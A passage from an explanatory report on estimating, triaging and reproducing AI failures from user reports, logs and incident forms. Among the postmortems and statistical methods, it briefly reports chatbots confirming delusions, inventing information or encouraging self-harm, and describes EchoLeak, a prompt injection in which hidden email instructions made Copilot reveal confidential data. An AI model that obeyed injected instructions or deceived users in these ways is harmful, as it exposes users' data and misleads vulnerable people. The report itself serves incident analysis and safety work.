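The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. This is a strong assumption for AI. Suppose there are really 50 obvious failures, such as gibberish, and 150 subtle ones. Users report 40% of the obvious failures and the monitor flags 60% of them, but neither catches any of the subtle ones. The lists again contain 20 and 30 failures, but now about 12 are on both, and the estimate is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. The estimate would be 50 however many subtle failures there were, because capture–recapture can only estimate failures that had a chance of getting onto both lists.

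Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 52 appeared in the American reports, 41 in the European notices and 16 in both. The formula gives an estimate of about 133 devices with problems, compared with the 77 that appeared in at least one source. But a manufacturer that learns of a serious fault may report it on both continents, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A device that was never sold in Europe is also unlikely to have a European notice, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Nobody knows which error is larger. However, another 22 devices needed a recall without appearing in either source, so the true number is at least 99.

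### Prevalence in conversation logs

Developers can search conversations directly instead of depending on reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% is over half a million people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

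These figures count people who have such conversations with ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Someone may be suicidal before opening the app and receive a good answer that includes a helpline number. Estimating the number of failures would require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations. OpenAI estimates that updates reduced the rate of inadequate responses on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but doesn't give the rate itself, which could have fallen, for example, from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

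The signs are also so rare that small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce an estimate of 0.05% even if nobody were unwell. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring failures because it also classifies what the assistant did. The researchers found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. "Potential" means the conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, whether or not it did. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual effects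 and found that in 0.018% of conversations, a user had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't reflect the user's own values.

That is about 270 conversations in their sample. If users rated 2% of them, the share that Nam and colleagues measured among Google's programmers, about five would have a rating.

The 0.018% figure is probably too low, since the researchers could only see effects that users mentioned in the same conversation. The classifier used for the first screening step also missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. The later classifier ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart.

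Despite their faults, logs provide a denominator, which reports almost never do. They are also suited to detecting what *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls standing conditions, which are harms that continue at a low level across many users without any single event to report. But a classifier run on logs finds only what its designers thought to look for, so it can miss unexpected problems that a user could report.

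### Why raw incident counts mislead

As the earlier formula for failure rates implies, the number of genuine reports grows with exposure, the failure rate and the channel's sensitivity. A tenfold rise in reports could therefore mean that the system has become ten times as dangerous, that ten times as many people are using it, or that a news story has made users ten times as likely to report failures.

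When reports about a device increase, it can be hard to tell whether the device is failing more often, being used more or being reported more readily. In 2021 the manufacturer of the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) says that the FDA received eight reports about the device in roughly its first three years, and at least 100 after the update. The later period was only slightly longer, so time on the market explains little of the increase. But the article doesn't give the number of operations in either period, and surgeons may be quicker to report a device once it includes AI.

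According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, two stroke victims are suing over the TruDi system, and one of them argues that it was safer before the update. Its current owner replies that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. The owner has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reports can't establish the cause. An increase this large is still a good reason to investigate, starting with how many operations there were.

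Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether harm is rising because AI has become more dangerous or because it is used more. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods and compares their growth. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if harm per use rises while exposure holds steady or grows. Two other categories cover falling exposure, and any remaining case is "unclassifiable".

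Their main case study asks how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with Americans who sought support.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
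| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The researchers estimate that the share of these conversations with a harmful reply fell from 60% to about 33%, while the total number of harmful replies rose because far more people were using chatbots. They therefore classify the trend as mitigating, though their model gives this only a 58.6% probability. Someone who looked only at the databases would conclude instead that chatbots had become several times more dangerous.

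The estimates in the last row are unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which use conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent ordinary use, so the true number of harmful replies may be far below 4 million. The researchers also applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. The downward trend in harm per conversation is more credible than the totals, because OpenAI separately reports an improvement in ordinary use.

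The database counts also depend on how each database collects reports. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news articles and groups those about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other. It can therefore count a later article about a death it has already recorded, such as a report that the family is suing, as a new incident. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of the most active stopped contributing, its count would fall even if AI systems were no safer.

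Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between two periods. If a database captures one case in 10,000 every year, its count still doubles when the harm doubles. But the bias has to stay constant, and lawsuits and press coverage about chatbots and suicide probably made such cases much more likely to enter a database in 2025 than in 2024.

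User ratings can drift in the same way. In Claude's feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* cannot determine whether the conversations themselves changed. It suggests that Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people sent feedback about those and troubling conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

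## Finding a real failure among noisy reports

Developers who receive complaints still have to work out which ones point to a real failure. Makers of ordinary software have the same problem. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier inspection of more than 7,000 issue reports, in which 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs didn't require a fix. What looks like a bug report can turn out to describe a user's mistake, an unsupported setup or a request for a new feature.

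AI assistants also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, even if the model hasn't changed. A complaint about the bad answer may be accurate without being evidence of a new fault.

Duplicates are another source of noise. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) examined 20,000 reports about Eclipse, a tool for programmers. Developers had fixed the problem in 64.4% of cases and had closed about 13% of the reports as duplicates, 8% because the software worked when they tried it, and 7% as invalid. Duplicates help show how many people a fault affects, but someone has to recognise them first. Kanatov and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the duplicate reports in three software projects had different severity ratings for the same problem.

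Some complaints are about deliberate changes by the developer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such change. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. They had noticed a real effect of the change rather than a bug, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

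Complaints also come in waves that have little to do with the number of failures. A campaign against a model's political answers could produce thousands of thumbs-down ratings in an afternoon, and news about one failure can prompt complaints about unrelated ones. Growth in use can also inflate a service's count of failures. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.72 million reports on Downdetector, a website where people report outages. The analysts counted a disruption whenever a service's daily reports exceeded ten times their median. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days among four AI assistants in early 2026. But Claude had received almost no reports in early 2025, when fewer people used it, and those months lowered its median for the whole period. An equally bad outage was therefore more likely to count as a disruption for Claude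 than for a service with steady use.

### Why most alerts are false

A developer might use software to pick out the complaints that deserve attention. Suppose 10,000 complaints arrive and 1% of them, or 100, reflect a real fault. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of these. Its specificity, the share of the other complaints that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900, or 495. Its precision is then

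90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

The filter catches most real faults and wrongly flags only a small share of ordinary complaints, but about six of every seven alerts are still false because real faults are so rare.

Making the filter more sensitive would barely help, since even perfect sensitivity would raise its precision to only 17%. If specificity rose from 95% to 99%, precision would rise to 48%. With a second, independent filter of the same accuracy, 77% of the complaints flagged by both would be real. But requiring both filters to flag a complaint would miss 19 of the 100 real faults instead of 10, and filters that rely on similar clues tend to make the same mistakes.

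Even at 15% precision, staff would have to read only 585 complaints instead of 10,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how long each one takes to investigate. Staff can check a report of a stray foreign character in seconds, but a claim that the assistant "got dumber" could take days.

### Grouping complaints by context

A developer can also look for unusual numbers of complaints without judging each one. Suppose 2,000 normally arrive each day and a new fault adds 30. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from the average, is the square root of the average. That is about 45 here, so 30 extra complaints are only 0.7 standard deviations. The count is at least 30 above average by chance on about one day in four.

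Suppose all 30 extra complaints concern conversations of more than 40 messages, which normally lead to 20 complaints a day. The standard deviation for this subgroup is about 4.5, so the day's count of 50 is 6.7 standard deviations above average. Under the Poisson assumption, a count of 50 or more would occur by chance about once in 80 million days.

Real complaints rarely arrive independently, because a single outage or popular post can prompt many at once. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used a different distribution for its incident counts because real counts vary more than the Poisson allows. If the subgroup's standard deviation were twice the Poisson value, the 30 extra complaints would put the count 3.4 standard deviations above average, which is still unusual but much less so than under the Poisson.

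Searching many subgroups creates false alarms too. If a developer watches 1,000 subgroups, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking alarming on an ordinary day, the developer will get an average of one false alarm a day. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the daily risk of any false alarm at 1%, the developer would allow each subgroup a risk of one in 100,000. A subgroup that normally sends 20 complaints would then trigger an alarm only if it sent at least 43. The 50 complaints in the example would still trigger an alarm, but a fault that added 15 complaints to the usual 20 would not.

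The grouping also has to match the fault. If the developer sorted the same complaints by country, the 30 extra ones might be spread over 30 countries and go unnoticed again. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together when they share a technical cause, a model capability or a context. Context is often the easiest of these to sort by at first, because nobody yet knows the cause.

### Comparing reports with other reports

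Drug-safety analysts often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they compare its reports with those for other medicines. Their simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It divides the share of one product's reports that mention a certain problem by the corresponding share for all other products. The same calculation works for two versions of an AI assistant, as in this invented example:

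| | Bad medical advice | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice app | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Text app | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |

PRR = (40 / 400) / (160 / 8,000) = 10% / 2% = 5.

Bad medical advice therefore makes up five times as large a share of complaints about the voice app. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The voice app easily meets all three conditions.

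But the ratio can't show that the voice app gives bad medical advice more often. Suppose people had 4 million voice conversations and 8 million text conversations. The voice app would have received 10 medical complaints per million conversations, and the text app 20. The voice app would look worse in the table only because its users complained so little about everything else.

A real problem can also go undetected. If a login failure brought in another 3,600 complaints about the voice app, complaints about medical advice would fall to 1% of the app's total and the PRR would fall to 0.5, even though the number of medical complaints hadn't changed. If both apps gave equally bad advice, the PRR could stay near 1 however dangerous the apps were.

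### A test that updates with every report

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some individual experiences make sense only alongside other people's, for example when a system harms one group more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to detect such patterns as reports arrive. Unlike the PRR, their test uses each group's share of the people who use the system. It works as follows:

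1. The analyst lists the groups to watch, which may overlap, and finds each group's share of all users.
2. The analyst chooses how overrepresented a group must be among the reports (a factor called β) and the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm (α).
3. Each time a report arrives, the test updates a score for every group.
4. If a group's score passes a threshold, the test flags that group.

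One version of the score works like a gambler's winnings. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test checks whether the group sends more than 20% of reports. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from this group, at odds that would let the gambler break even on average if the group's share were exactly 20%. With the largest stake allowed, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the true share is higher than 20%, the money tends to grow. The test adjusts the stake based on earlier reports.

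The threshold is the number of groups divided by α. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the gambler needs $290. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most one in 290, so the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the 29 groups is at most 10%. An analyst can therefore check after every report without raising this risk above 10%, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test every day would eventually produce a "significant" result by chance.

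The other version counts each group's reports and compares the count with a limit that includes a margin for chance. It has a strict form and a faster, approximate form whose guarantee holds only when there are many reports.

The test assumes that the analyst knows each group's share of users. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports are independent and that the mix of people who report stays the same. A flagged group is overrepresented among reports, but this might be because its members report more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming that the group sends at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average. Its risk of harm is then at least β / b times the average. With a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. However, the analyst can't determine b from the reports alone.

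Dai and colleagues first tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and α at 10%, and went through the reports in the order they had arrived in 2021. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. The approximate counting version flagged them after 34 reports and the strict counting version after 69. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers had selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, so somebody would have had to suspect that side effect first.

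Their second data set covered 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. The researchers divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who would report. With β at 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged first had about 1.7 times the average risk. With β at 1.8, it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. The approximate counting version was faster but less reliable. In one setting, where applicants in worse financial health were more likely to complain, the first groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

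For AI failures, the groups could be contexts, such as long conversations or a particular business's assistant. Developers could often get each context's share of use from their logs. In the earlier example, six of 600 daily complaints come from one airline's assistant, which handles one conversation in 10,000. If a developer could identify the airline and watched 100 contexts with the same settings, the betting version would flag the airline's assistant at about the end of the second day. But the independence assumption would fail if one customer's viral post led hundreds of others to complain.

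### Sorting reports with language models

Language models can read more complaints than any team of people, but their accuracy depends heavily on the task. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* tested six models on sorting 428 software reports into non-bugs, bugs in the project itself and bugs with an outside origin. The best accuracy was 82.7%, up from 81.5% before the researchers asked separately whether a bug was real and where it came from. A filter with similar accuracy would be weak at finding rare failures. If 1% of complaints described real failures and the filter had 83% sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be correct.

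Kanatov and colleagues tested two small models that can run on a laptop. After training on 16,000 Eclipse reports, one found 36% of the critical bugs. The other found 69% of them, but only 21% of the minor ones. Both models date from 2024, and larger or newer ones may well do better.

Lambros and Wilson had three much larger models vote on the category of 6,639 records, mostly about security problems in AI software. Human checks found 93% precision for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, but 13% for attacks on the databases that some AI systems search. More than a third of the records did not concern flaws in language models. A developer that has measured precision and sensitivity can correct its totals by multiplying the number of flagged reports by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity, but this doesn't show which flagged reports are real.

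Models can also group similar reports, which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared models' groupings of errors with those of human annotators. Asking a model directly for groups worked for strong models and small data sets, but building the groups cumulatively was more robust. Even so, agreement with the annotators ranged from high to rather low across data sets.

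To find duplicates, *PROBE* (2026) used a similarity check to remove unlikely pairs of reports, then used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to classify whether the remaining pairs described the same bug. The similarity check kept 472 of 474 duplicates in a new set of reports, but that figure doesn't show how accurately Gemini classified them. The reports listed the file and line number of each bug, which a chatbot user can't provide.

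*LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (Tavakoli, Bankey and Bravo, 2026) comes closer to grouping by context. It describes a system that sorts a tax authority's feedback into fixed categories and tracks which topics are emerging, persisting or disappearing in each demographic group. Tax officers review the results. Fixed categories make it easy to compare months, but a new kind of failure can be missed if it is sorted into an existing category.

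### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

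The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

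The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third arose at about the same time, when Anthropic changed the way its models choose each word. The change exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and the fault sometimes excluded the most likely word from consideration. Whether the fault appeared depended on what the chip had just been doing and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

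Users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. A routing bug sent some conversations to the wrong server, and they tended to return there, so one person could get a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Three bugs were producing different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints looked like a random decline in quality.

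Anthropic's own tests didn't show the decline. The company relied on standard benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it later said its evaluations had been too noisy. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final answer can miss them.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed to identify the bugs.

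Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Grouping complaints by server might have helped. Suppose 2,000 complaints a day were normal and a misrouted request was ten times as likely as any other to cause one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, complaints about the affected servers would rise from 16 to 160 a day, while the total would rise by only 7%. But users couldn't see which server had answered them, so only Anthropic could have made this comparison.

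Anthropic reversed the change behind the foreign characters on 2 September. It fixed the routing error on 4 September, although the fix did not reach every platform until mid-September. User reports helped it spot that the compiler fault probably affected the model Opus 3 too, and it reversed the relevant change there on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had been unable to reproduce the fault in that model.

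The company then developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned tools to investigate user feedback without weakening privacy.

### Similar investigations since then

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. Neither its staff's own use nor its main product statistics had shown a problem. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how the company changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The company hoped to get enough feedback to notice if one type of hardware did worse than the others. With this information and better tools, the team sorted through more than 100 issues a day.

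OpenAI concluded that the complaints came from a combination of several small problems and changes in how people used Codex, not from a single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to make room for more. A separate bug made it switch languages in the middle of an answer, but this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users also said Codex had become slower. Average response times had in fact improved, but examples from users showed the model repeating tasks with longer and longer waits.

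Anthropic had a similar experience in the spring of 2026, despite the changes it had made after the three bugs. In its April account, it again traced a confusing set of complaints to three causes, and again said that the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first. The first cause was the deliberate cut in reasoning on 4 March. The second was a bug introduced on 26 March in Claude Code sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when the user returned, but it kept doing so at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April that told Claude to keep its answers short.

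Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction to be brief. When Anthropic later tested individual lines of the prompt with a wider set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because people used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

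LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) is more critical, accusing Anthropic of silently making the product worse for seven weeks while users assumed the problem was their own. "Silently" is a little unfair to the March change, which Anthropic had explained in an in-product message. LeadDev also argues that silence during an incident encourages speculation, which adds to the noise engineers have to sort through.

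## What a report must record for a failure to be reproduced

Suppose the airline's customer sends the model's developer a screenshot of the advice to take the $150 voucher. The screenshot shows the bad answer but not the airline's system prompt, which caused it. An engineer who asks the same question without that prompt will probably see the model recommend the refund, and may dismiss the complaint as a mistake.

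A model's reply depends on everything it receives and on the servers that run it. To reproduce a failure, an engineer may need:

- the full conversation, since some failures appear only after many turns
- the system prompt
- stored memory, meaning whatever the assistant has kept from earlier conversations
- any documents, emails or web pages the system retrieved, as they were at the time
- the tools the model could use, and its permissions
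- the exact model version (the name "GPT-4o" covered the model both before and after the sycophantic update)
- sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words
- the time and the serving route, meaning the platform and servers that handled the request (the source of Anthropic's routing bug)

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers or payment accounts. Reproducing their failures also requires a record of the sequence of actions and the state of the outside systems they used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's order history. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the history and gives generic advice instead. An engineer who repeats the question an hour later may get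 a good answer.

Recreating the conditions of a failure can be harder than repeating the question. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), a study of automated bug reproduction in web applications, found that real reports often depend on files, data or settings that the test setup lacks. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a tool that tries to reproduce bugs in the software around AI agents. With three models running the tool, problems with the software environment were the sole cause of 128 of 162, 133 of 180 and 171 of 179 failed attempts. Some of these problems were the tool's own, such as a full disk, so the figures overstate how often a better bug report would have helped.

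### When the same input gives different outputs

Even with a complete record, a model may not give the same answer twice. Engineers can set a model to always choose the most likely next word, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the output can still vary with how the servers group requests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure was caused by a real defect, chance or something in the environment.

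Engineers therefore have to run the same record many times. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the exact form of the earlier 3/f rule gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At p = 2%, this gives 149 runs. A single rerun would miss the failure 98% of the time, and ten reruns would all miss it 82% of the time.

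Some failures recur much more often. *PreAct* (2026) reports that three similar failures of a computer-using agent recurred in five of five, four of five and two of five repeats. If the third failure's true p is 40%, six runs are enough, but five repeats give only a rough estimate of p. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a fault appears only when servers are busy, 149 runs under light load may all succeed.

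Failing to reproduce a problem is therefore weak evidence that the report was false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a complaint describes a real failure, one that occurs in 2% of runs when its trigger is present. If the record is complete, 149 runs without the failure reduce that chance to about 5%. But suppose 30% of records of real failures omit the trigger, and the failure never occurs without it. The same 149 runs then reduce the chance only to 25%, and more runs could never bring it below 23%. At that point the engineer would do better to ask for the missing context.

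It can also make sense to act without reproducing the fault, as Anthropic did with the compiler fault in Sonnet 4.

### Isolating the trigger

Once engineers can reproduce a failure, they can look for its trigger by changing one element of the context at a time. In the airline case, they might run the full record, then remove the customer's stored memory, then restore the memory and remove the system prompt. If the voucher advice disappears only when they remove the system prompt, the system prompt is the trigger.

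*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) uses this approach to compare ways of telling an agent that an action has failed. The researchers restarted the agent from the same point with the same history, using software that gave identical output on every rerun. Any difference in the agent's next action therefore came from how it was told about the error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the general principle in its title, which is that blaming a failure on something in an agent's history requires running a version in which that history is different.

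Finding the trigger by removing one element at a time takes many runs when failures are rare. If the failure occurs in 2% of runs, testing eight elements with 149 runs each takes 1,192 runs. Removing an irrelevant element doesn't change the failure rate, but there is still a 5% chance that none of the 149 runs fail, which would make the element look like the trigger. If seven of the eight elements are irrelevant, the chance of at least one such false result is about 30%, so engineers should repeat any test that seems to have found the cause.

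Removing one element at a time can also mislead when elements interact. Suppose the assistant's memory and a retrieved document both contain the same wrong refund rule. Removing only one doesn't stop the failure, so neither seems to matter, but removing both does stop it. Deleting part of a conversation also shortens it, which may itself prevent the failure. Replacing the deleted passage with neutral text of the same length would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length.

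Engineers can also swap the model. *PreAct* reports four tasks that failed in every repeat with both Claude and Google's Gemini. It traces these failures to the interfaces the agent was using, such as a status bar that showed out-of-date readings, and not to the agent's reasoning.

### What investigators of agent incidents need

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for finding the causes of agent incidents. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to individual mistakes. They look for causes in three places:

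- System factors stay the same across uses. They include training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors are the particular task, the tools and the information available, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers use the term for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

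The boundaries between categories are loose, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they treat the system prompt as a system factor, but for a developer whose model serves thousands of businesses, each business's prompt is part of the context.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts explain the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Each problem would need a different fix. To find out which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning traces (the text it generates while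 working towards an answer). Even the traces might not settle the question, since they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The framework calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Ezell and colleagues want the initial report to contain relevant log extracts with sensitive details removed, the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and a description of each tool. Developers and deployers would keep the rest for investigators, including complete logs from every component, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. For a severe incident, investigators might also get access to the same model version in the same software environment.

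Ezell and colleagues also compare where incident reports go. Public databases combine cases from many companies but lack the logs needed to find a specific cause. Developers have the logs, and OpenAI's feedback form lets users attach a conversation ID, which staff can use to find the right ones. But outsiders can't check a developer's analysis, and the developer has little incentive to publish it. They argue that legal reporting could overcome both problems, because governments can require the relevant information, set standards for the analysis and combine reports from many companies. The law could do this, but the official forms collect much less information than it could require.

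### What the official forms ask for

California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable AI models, lists four items for a report of a critical safety incident. Developers and the public can submit these reports confidentially through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES).

The EU has two templates for reporting serious AI incidents. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), which the European Commission released as a draft for consultation, covers uses that the law treats as especially risky, such as screening job applicants. The other template, from November 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It follows the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European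 Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the information required.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal for a reporting form that any country could adopt. The form has 29 criteria, selected from 88 candidates, and seven of them are mandatory.

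| Information | SB 53 | EU draft for high-risk systems | EU template for general-purpose models | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of incident | Dates of incident, detection and awareness that it is reportable | Start and end dates | Optional |
| What happened | Short, plain statement and why it qualifies | What went wrong and its effects | Chain of events, harm and victims | Description, harm type and severity |
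| System involved | Only whether internal use of a model was involved | Name, model and software version | Model | Name and version optional |
| Inputs or conversation | Not listed | No field | Inputs used, as part of the root cause analysis | No separate field, but supporting material is mandatory |
| Cause | Not listed | Likely cause, then root cause in the final report | Root cause analysis, including outputs and failed safeguards | The AI system's role; details optional |
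| Steps to reproduce | Not listed | No field | Not listed | Optional |
| Related patterns | Not listed | No field | Patterns found in monitoring, including near misses | No field |

None of the four has a dedicated field for stored memory, sampling settings or serving route. A company could add these in a free-text answer, but nothing prompts it to. The EU draft for high-risk systems has fields for serial number, batch number and firmware version, which suit reports about a faulty machine better than reports about a long chatbot conversation.

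The airline's customer could complete all seven mandatory OECD fields with a title, a description, contact details, a screenshot, a severity level, "economic" harm and "direct cause". The report would be valid without naming the airline, the model or the date, but an engineer would have very little information for reproducing the failure.

The EU template for general-purpose models comes closest to what an engineer needs, because it asks for inputs and outputs. But providers can leave the root cause analysis out of their initial report. The template also has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out, so an authority might mistake an early guess for a settled conclusion.

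Short forms can still be a reasonable choice. Sidhu and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a report should contain enough for a causal analysis or simply identify incidents that deserve investigation. Asking for less at first probably brings in more reports, and an authority can request details later, but only if somebody has kept the rest of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues' template lets people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and asks them to describe what the system did before suggesting why.

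### Fuller records and privacy

The records most useful for reproducing a failure are often the most private. A full conversation can contain a diagnosis, a family argument or a company's secrets, and an assistant's memory may hold months of such details. Model versions, sampling settings and serving routes reveal much less about the user, so developers can keep them with fewer privacy concerns.

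An app could partly address this by asking users who file a report for consent to attach the conversation and technical settings, much as other software offers to send diagnostic data after a crash. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for details that only the users have, such as browser settings or installed software. But people with the most embarrassing conversations are probably the least likely to agree, and a user can't consent on behalf of a friend or patient discussed in the conversation. Users also can't provide a system prompt they have never seen.

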